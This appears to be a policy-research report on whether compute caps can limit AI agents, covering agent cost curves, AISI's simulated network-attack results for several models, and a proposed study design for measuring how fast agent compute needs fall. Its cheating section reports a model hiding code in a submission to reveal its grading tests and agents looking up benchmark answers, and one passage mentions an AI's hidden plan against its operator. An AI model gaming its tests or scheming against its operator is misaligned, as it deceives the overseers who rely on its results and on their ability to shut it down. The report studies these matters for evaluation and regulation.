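- On self-contained programming problems, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that independent attempts beat an agent that kept revising its work for the same money. It tested only one agent framework and does not extend the result to software engineering.

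### Ord's cost curves

If long tasks take ever more computing, the most capable agents may be too expensive to use. Ord looked for signs of this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task. To get an hourly cost, he divided the cost of a task by the number of hours it would take a skilled person.

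Ord marked two points on each curve. The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can do (its horizon), and beyond it the returns diminish. The saturation point is where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the horizon would take about 1,000 times the spending.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They were far more expensive near the limit of their abilities:

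- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much.
- o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and it failed half of those tasks.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's headline trend.

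Ord listed several weaknesses in his analysis. It covers few models, and he did not fit trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. Some curves jump at the end because the model did not submit its answer until the last moment, which makes the plateau hard to locate. The prices for OpenAI's models appeared to be estimates and may be several times too high. The threshold for saturation is also arbitrary.

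Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers a different explanation for rising costs. A person also needs about twice as long for a job twice the size, so a higher total doesn't indicate inefficiency. The relevant measure is the cost as a share of what a person would charge. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 probably came from models handling larger tasks at about the same share, but it illustrates this with invented data. AISI's later measurements fit proportional cost fairly well. Across cyber and software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful runs that used the fewest tokens.

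### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds mainly to a related essay in which Ord argued that newer training methods make models more expensive to run, but it also addresses his cost curves. Ord compared models that were the best available when they were released, so his data cannot show how much cheaper the same ability becomes afterwards.

In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

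Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because the cost of the longest feasible task can rise while the cost of every fixed task falls. Suppose that in a year the longest feasible task becomes eight times as long, the compute needed for any fixed task falls to a fifth, and compute is proportional to task length. The new longest task then needs 1.6 times as much compute as the previous longest task needed a year earlier.

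How fast a compute cap erodes depends on which task is held fixed. Ord's curves help show how far above the cap a new ability starts. An agent that reaches its full horizon only at saturation, where more compute stops helping, may need far more compute than the cap allows. The erosion rate then determines how long the ability stays above the cap.

Epoch AI's estimate does not establish that rate for agents, because FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems. According to the reply, heavily distilled models seem brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and models below some size may lack strong general agentic ability however developers distil them. If so, the compute needed for agent work could stop falling at a higher level than the compute needed for chat.

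### The 32-step network attack

AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network is one of the few long tests with published results for many models. The table gives results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
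| GPT-5.5 | No figure | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | No figure | 6 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results for Opus 4.6 and the earlier Mythos Preview, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports those for GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview. By the time Kimi K3 appeared, UK AISI and CAISI had seen one of the two most reliable closed models finish in six of ten attempts and the other in seven.

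The token allowance made a large difference. No model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no successes. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had plateaued, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the later Mythos Preview at a high one.

A cheaper model can be efficient at first and then get stuck. AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. Its early efficiency would have been a poor guide to how many tokens the whole attack would take.

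Price differences between models are large enough for even rare successes to matter. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek's model completed one attack in 100, a complete attack would cost about $119 on average. If it always got stuck at the same step, more attempts wouldn't help. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish these cases, because a model with a 1% chance of success would fail all ten about 90% of the time.

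### Which harms tolerate failure

Harms fall into three groups according to what they demand of the model:

- **Many cheap attempts.** Irregular describes attackers who target large numbers of systems, face few consequences for failing and need only occasional success. Searching for security flaws is similar. In one AISI project, a model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens.
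- **One long unbroken effort.** A covert intrusion into a well-defended system belongs here, because a failure can alert the defenders or close the route for good. So does a hidden plan by an AI system against its own operator, who could shut it down at the first sign of trouble.
- **Work that a narrow system can do.** Aguirre's example of an expert virology system needs deep knowledge of one field, but little breadth or coherence over long stretches of work.

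The argument's third premise holds only for the second group. In the first group, compression weakens a cap whenever it lowers c/p, even if it makes the model much less reliable. The compressed model in the opening example halves the compute per success, so it weakens the cap for harms in this group. But it doesn't weaken the cap for a harm that requires at least a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, because it falls short of that threshold.

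Some operations belong to more than one group. For example, an attacker may be able to search for a flaw many times unnoticed but have only one chance to exploit it. Cheap models could then do the searching, and a more reliable model could exploit the flaw.

Abilities that matter when failure has consequences may also improve more slowly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on individual network-attack tasks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the first two scores had little room to rise, so it is weak evidence that these abilities improve at different rates.

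AISI's network test does not measure the second group well. It requires many dependent steps, but the network has no active defenders, and the test does not penalise the agent for actions that would trigger an alarm. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), argues that tests now probably need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Cheaper models' success rates could fall sharply in such a test, since each extra mistake would add to the risk of discovery.

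### Attempts under a rate cap

A rate cap limits how many attempts an actor can make at once, but it restricts a single agent much less. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is one five-millionth of Aguirre's cap. One reliable agent could therefore keep working without interruption at full speed, and the cap would mainly restrict large groups of agents.

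Without a cap, those groups could be very large. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Many agents can also act together. METR reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Independent attempts don't have to run at the same time, so a patient actor can make them one after another. If C is the capped rate in FLOP/s and c is the compute per attempt in FLOP,

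expected time to one success = c / (p × C)

Passing 100 million tokens through the weights of the 100-billion-parameter model in one attempt takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, before accounting for the extra computing for attention and the savings from caching. Aguirre's cap would allow five such attempts every second. Under a cap of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100 chip, each attempt would take five and a half hours. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the actor would still need only a little over two days on average to succeed.

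Delay protects the target only if something changes in the meantime, such as defenders repairing the flaw. For the three models from the start, the next table shows the chance of at least one success before a deadline, assuming that retries are free and the cap allows a given amount of computing in that time.

| Computing possible before the deadline | Large (cost 100, 50%) | Compressed (cost 10, 10%) | Compressed (cost 10, 2%) |
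|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 88% | 33% |
| 100 | 50% | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 0% | 19% | 4% |

Under the strictest cap, the large model can't finish one attempt in time, while the better compressed model succeeds almost one time in five. A strict cap therefore increases the advantage of models that need less computing, for harms that have a deadline and allow repeated attempts without penalty. Without a deadline, the actor can wait, unless a separate limit on total computing ends the effort first.

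## How to measure whether agents gain more slowly

No study has measured how fast the compute needed for long agentic tasks falls. Researchers could measure this by running the same models on short, narrow and long tasks and counting the operations each model needs to reach a fixed success rate. The long tasks are the main obstacle because a precise result takes hundreds of different tasks and thousands of runs. Choices that matter little for chat, such as the harness or how to score cheating, can also change an agent's result by a large factor.

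### The quantity to measure

For each kind of task k, researchers need one number at each date:

M_k(t) = least compute per attempt at which any model available at date t reaches success rate s

The erosion rate for that kind of task, between dates t₀ and t₁ in years, is

r_k = (M_k(t₀) / M_k(t₁))^(1 / (t₁ − t₀))

In logs, the two rates differ by ln r_chat − ln r_agent. The equivalent ratio, r_chat / r_agent, is easier to read and gives the factor by which agents fall behind chat each year. The figures in the table are invented.

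| Kind of task | Least compute at the start | One year later | Erosion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10^14 FLOP | 10^13 FLOP | 10x |
| Long-horizon agentic | 10^19 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP | 4x |

Here agents fall behind by a factor of 2.5 a year. Tripling both agent figures would leave the agents' rate at 4x, so a constant disadvantage does not affect the result.

Leaderboards that plot score against average cost can understate the compute an agent needs for each task it tries. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on nine agent benchmarks and drew a line through the best combinations of accuracy and cost. The line includes averages a user could get by choosing at random between two agents, or between an agent and none. For example, if an agent solves every task it tries but skips half of them at random, it scores 50% at half the average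 cost. Each attempt still needs the full compute, so a study of a compute cap should count only agents that try every task.

### The steps of a study

1. **Write tasks of all three kinds in one subject.** For databases, a chat task could be a question about a query, a narrow task could be turning a request into a query, and a long task could be moving a company's records to new software. A second subject would guard against the chance that developers have trained heavily on the first.
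2. **Include the same work at several lengths.** Chains of 1, 10 and 100 linked steps would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, as Zhao proposes. Human time is a poor substitute for counting steps. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of software repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour.
3. **Match tasks by when models first managed them.** Emberson and Roodman found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level. Exam questions that models mastered two years ago are therefore a bad comparison for agent tasks they mastered this year.
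4. **Keep some tasks secret.** The main estimate should come from these, since training on public questions can distort rates of decline, as Zhu found.
5. **Run open-weight models on the researchers' own machines.** Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and that services which resell access could supply different quantizations under one name.
6. **Run every model at several compute budgets.** This shows where its success rate crosses 50% and 80%.
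7. **Fix the error budget.** Running each test with two and with ten permitted errors would expose the kind of damage that a generous budget hides.
8. **Allow the best harness available at each date.** People trying to get the most from a capped amount of compute would use it too.
9. **Run compressed models beside their originals.** The copies should face the same short, narrow and long tasks.
10. **Publish the method and the predictions before the runs.** Zhu's estimates of the price decline depended heavily on the method, so researchers who choose one afterwards can pick the answer they like.

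### Counting operations at each budget

For a model with full attention, the operations in one attempt are

FLOP per attempt ≈ 2N × T + 4 × L × d × A

As before, N is the number of active parameters, L the number of layers and d the attention width. T is the number of tokens the model newly reads or writes, and A is the sum of the context lengths at those tokens. Cached text adds nothing to T, but it increases A every time the model processes another token. For sparse attention, A counts only the tokens the model attends to, and researchers have to add the computation used to select them.

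The total should include failed calls and calls to any helper models. Aguirre's definition of Output Compute would also cover the operations of the agent's tools, so a study meant to inform his cap should log those operations separately.

Prices can't replace a count of operations. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen 80% since its release. A study that measured cost in dollars would record that as a fivefold gain even if o3 used as many operations as before. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific tasks for agents, avoids this by applying one frozen list of prices to all runs, but those prices still include each provider's profit margin. Token counts don't depend on prices, but they give a token from a small model the same weight as one from a large model. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues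 counted tokens, but on only one when they measured cost in dollars.

Researchers also can't assume that a lower reasoning setting uses less compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores and costs on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off, and 62.7% for $26,098 at the maximum setting. But in 21 of the 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, more reasoning left accuracy the same or lowered it.

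The budget also limits how much compute goes into attempts that will fail. In the runs by Bai and colleagues, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on repairs that every model failed than on repairs that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million. A generous limit would therefore make Kimi K2 look less efficient than a strict limit would.

### Compressed copies

The quantization study by Jang and colleagues is a good model for the ninth step. They measured the noise by repeating one set of 456 episodes unchanged, and the average score moved by about 1.5 points. They also calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks, because four attempts at the same task are not independent.

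A full study would also test pruned and distilled models, and repeat the comparison for each new generation to see whether any extra loss on long tasks grows.

### Predictions to publish in advance

The following thresholds are one possible choice. A gap of 1.25x a year compounds to about 2x in three years, which is large enough to matter to a regulator.

| 95% interval for r_chat / r_agent | Compressed models' extra loss on long tasks, if compression is the cause | Conclusion |
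|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 1.25 | Grows with each generation | Agents gain more slowly |
| Entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 | Stays about the same | Agents gain about equally fast |
| Entirely below 0.8 | Shrinks | Agents gain faster |
| Anything else | Any pattern | The study has not settled the matter |

The first column shows whether agents gained more slowly, and the second helps test whether compression explains the difference. If agents gained more slowly while the extra loss from compression stayed the same, something other than compression would be the cause.

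The secret tasks can also help check whether agents really gain more slowly than chat. Suppose chat gains 10x a year on public questions but only 4x on secret ones, the same rate as agents. The published chat rates would then be too high, and agents would not be gaining more slowly.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose researchers want to tell a 50% success rate from a 45% one. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of independent runs for each of the two agents is

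n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.45, this comes to about 1,560 runs. A 10-point difference would take about 385 runs, and a 2.5-point difference more than 6,000.

These figures assume a different task for every run. Repeating tasks is easier than writing new ones, but each repeat adds less information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% on the hardest task to 100% on the easiest. Applied to the 5-point comparison, his formula gives these requirements for each agent:

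| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 2 | 1,040 | 2,080 |
| 4 | 780 | 3,120 |
| 8 | 650 | 5,200 |
| Unlimited | 520 | Unlimited |

The minimum number of tasks depends on how much results differ between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is one third in Miller's example. If it were 0.6, a study would need at least 940 tasks, however often it repeated each one. A study needs even more tasks if some are related. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test.

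Few collections contain close to 520 long tasks. The METR sample that Tadepalli used has only 15 that take a person more than four hours. With 15 tasks and Miller's spread of difficulty, a success rate would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction, even with unlimited runs of each task.

Researchers need fewer tasks if they give both agents the same ones and compare the results task by task. If the two agents' chances of success correlate at 0.9 across tasks, researchers using four runs per task would need about 310 tasks instead of 780. This works for comparing a model with its compressed copy, or an old model with a new one, but not for comparing chat with agent tasks, which are different by design.

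Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the noise in agent scores in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running several coding agents ten times each on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The highest and lowest scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. According to the summary of their power analysis in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain would take about 9 runs of the benchmark (4,500 attempts), and detecting a 1-point gain would take about 36 (18,000 attempts).

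Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs when they turned off the randomness in a model's choice of tokens, and one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### From success rates to erosion rates

A small error in the measured success rate can cause a large error in the estimate of compute. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, o4-mini scored 27% on one scientific benchmark at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. If a study measured the lowest cost of reaching 28%, a 1-point error in o4-mini's score could change the result about fivefold.

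Suppose each doubling of compute raises the success rate by 5 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. With 1,560 independent runs, the 95% margin on the success rate is about 2.5 points, so the compute needed to reach 50% is uncertain by a factor of 1.4. Comparing erosion rates takes four such estimates, for chat and agents at two dates each, which makes the comparison uncertain by a factor of 2.

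A longer study spreads this error over more years, so the uncertainty in the yearly ratio would fall from a factor of 2 after one year to 1.4 after two and 1.2 after four. If agents and chat gained equally fast, confirming it with the thresholds above would take about four years. Researchers can save time by running old open-weight models on new secret tasks, but no model from four years ago could do the long tasks.

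Choosing the agent that uses the least compute from among many creates another error, because the agent chosen often had a lucky set of runs. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the agent on one set of runs and estimating its compute from a new set.

Long tasks are expensive to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. At that rate, 3,120 similar runs would cost about $5,700. One full attempt at AISI's network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 3,120 attempts would cost about $265,000 for a single agent at a single budget.

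Measuring partial progress gives more information from each run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* used 52 runs of one coding task for each combination it tested and graded the finished work on a continuous scale. The results are precise for that task but provide little evidence about other tasks. An agent can also make steady partial progress without finishing, so completion should remain the main outcome.

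### Cheating

METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the first and last figures are more than 16 months of progress apart.

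Cheating can distort an erosion rate because it is often cheaper than doing the work. If newer models cheat more, a study that counts cheating as success would overstate the efficiency gain. Counting it as failure would understate the gain when the model could have solved the task honestly. METR discarded the runs with cheating, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

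It is safest to count cheating as failure in the main estimate, report all three versions, and repair and rerun any task a model exploited. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so every model should get the same explicit rules. Researchers also have to read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online.

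### The choice of harness

Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own features. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The OpenAI harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It was also cheaper, at $18,817 for the best score. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in the OpenAI harness.

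OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and condensing old text raised the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress in the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published without a warning. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7% rather than 99.9%.

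ARC Prize now reports results from both a common harness and the developer's own, because the first allows a fair comparison of models and the second shows what a model can do in use. The second matters more for a compute cap. But a study also has to test old models in the best harness of their time, or it will attribute to the new model efficiency gains that were already available. It should then run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses to show how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the harness.

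Using the same plain harness throughout the study would probably understate agents' gains relative to chat, because a better harness can preserve an agent's earlier reasoning, while a model that answers in a single reply has none to preserve. If better models cut the compute agents need to a third in a year and a better harness halves it again, agents gain 6x, but a study with a fixed harness would report 3x.

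The best harness depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness and OpenAI's models with another. Two pairings of model and harness cost $171 and $1,577 to run on the same benchmark, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the harness differed, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

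### Saturated tests and unequal machines

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. In OpenAI's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, so scores on the test have little room to rise. Researchers can still use it to measure reductions in compute by lowering the budget until the success rate drops to 50%.

Benchmark maintainers have a good reason to replace saturated tasks, but researchers can then no longer compare the cost of reaching a given score across versions. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, removed saturated tasks in version 4.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that eight tasks were removed and 20 revised, leaving 66. A 50% score on the new version therefore represents different work from a 50% score on the old one. Researchers should keep the original tasks fixed, start a second series for new tasks, and run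 both for at least a year to compare how quickly costs change in each.

The computers that agents work on can also change the result. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with unlimited memory and processing power than with strict limits. Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, they let agents solve tasks in ways that had been impossible, such as by installing large software packages.

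If success rises 5 points with each doubling of compute, a 6-point change caused by unequal test resources would look like a 2.3-fold efficiency gain. This would affect only the agents, because answering a chat question does not require the model to run anything. Every model should therefore be tested with the same resources. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences under 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

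### What cost leaderboards already supply

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides much of what such a study needs. Kapoor and colleagues built software that runs agents in parallel and records their tokens and costs, and they published the complete logs. But they designed the leaderboard to help people choose an agent, so it lacks most of the comparisons needed to calculate an erosion rate.

| Requirement | Already available | Missing |
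|---|---|---|
| Compute per attempt | Dollars and tokens for each agent (Kapoor and colleagues) | Operations |
| Several budgets | Two reasoning settings for some models (Kapoor and colleagues); six for Astra (ARC Prize) | The budget at which each model reaches 50% |
| Comparable tasks | Nine benchmarks from coding, science, web use and customer service (Kapoor and colleagues) | Chat, narrow and long tasks in one subject |
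| Comparison over time | Frozen prices (*AstaBench*) | Fixed secret tasks, with the best harness of each date |
| Compressed models | None on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Copies tested beside their originals |

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) also notes that the leaderboard's data include only two harnesses per benchmark and between 13 and 38 agents, counting each combination of model and harness as one agent. Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers agents too, but its leaderboard did not give comparable detail on the cost of each run.

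Researchers could use the published logs to estimate operations for DeepSeek V3 and R1, whose designs are public, but R1 was never among the most cost-efficient models on any of the nine benchmarks. For closed models, developers would have to disclose the operations per token, perhaps to an auditor or regulator instead of the public. Without that disclosure, a study can measure only the open-weight frontier. The erosion rate of that frontier would still be useful if open models stay about the same number of months behind closed ones.

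### The cost of assuming the wrong rate

Suppose a regulator believes that agent efficiency improves only 3x a year and divides the cap by three each year. If it actually improves 10x a year, the cap allows (10/3)² ≈ 11 times as much agent work after two years as it did at the start. If the regulator instead follows a published rate of 10x while agent efficiency improves only 3x a year, the cap allows only (3/10)² = 9% as much agent work after two years as it did at the start.

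| Cap divided each year by | Agents' real gain per year | Allowance after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10x | 3.3x | 11x | 37x |
| 10 | 3x | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 5.5 | 10x | 1.8x | 3.3x | 6x |
| 5.5 | 3x | 55% | 30% | 16% |

A cap that initially allowed 1,000 copies of an agent would allow about 11,000 after two years in the first case and 90 in the second. The second error is probably easier to notice, because companies would complain when their lawful work no longer fit under the cap. The first might go unnoticed until someone used the extra capacity to do harm.

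A regulator who can't tell which rate is right could divide the cap by 5.5, which is midway between the two in proportional terms. Whichever rate is right, the cap would then be off by a factor of about 3.3 after two years. A higher divisor makes sense if a cap that is too loose is much more dangerous than one that is too strict.

Regular measurement would make the forecast less important. A regulator who knows how much compute agents need today can set the cap from that figure and rely on an assumed rate only until the next review. In the example above, 1,560 runs measured the compute to within a factor of 1.4, while a wrong rate causes an error of a factor of 3.3 in one year.
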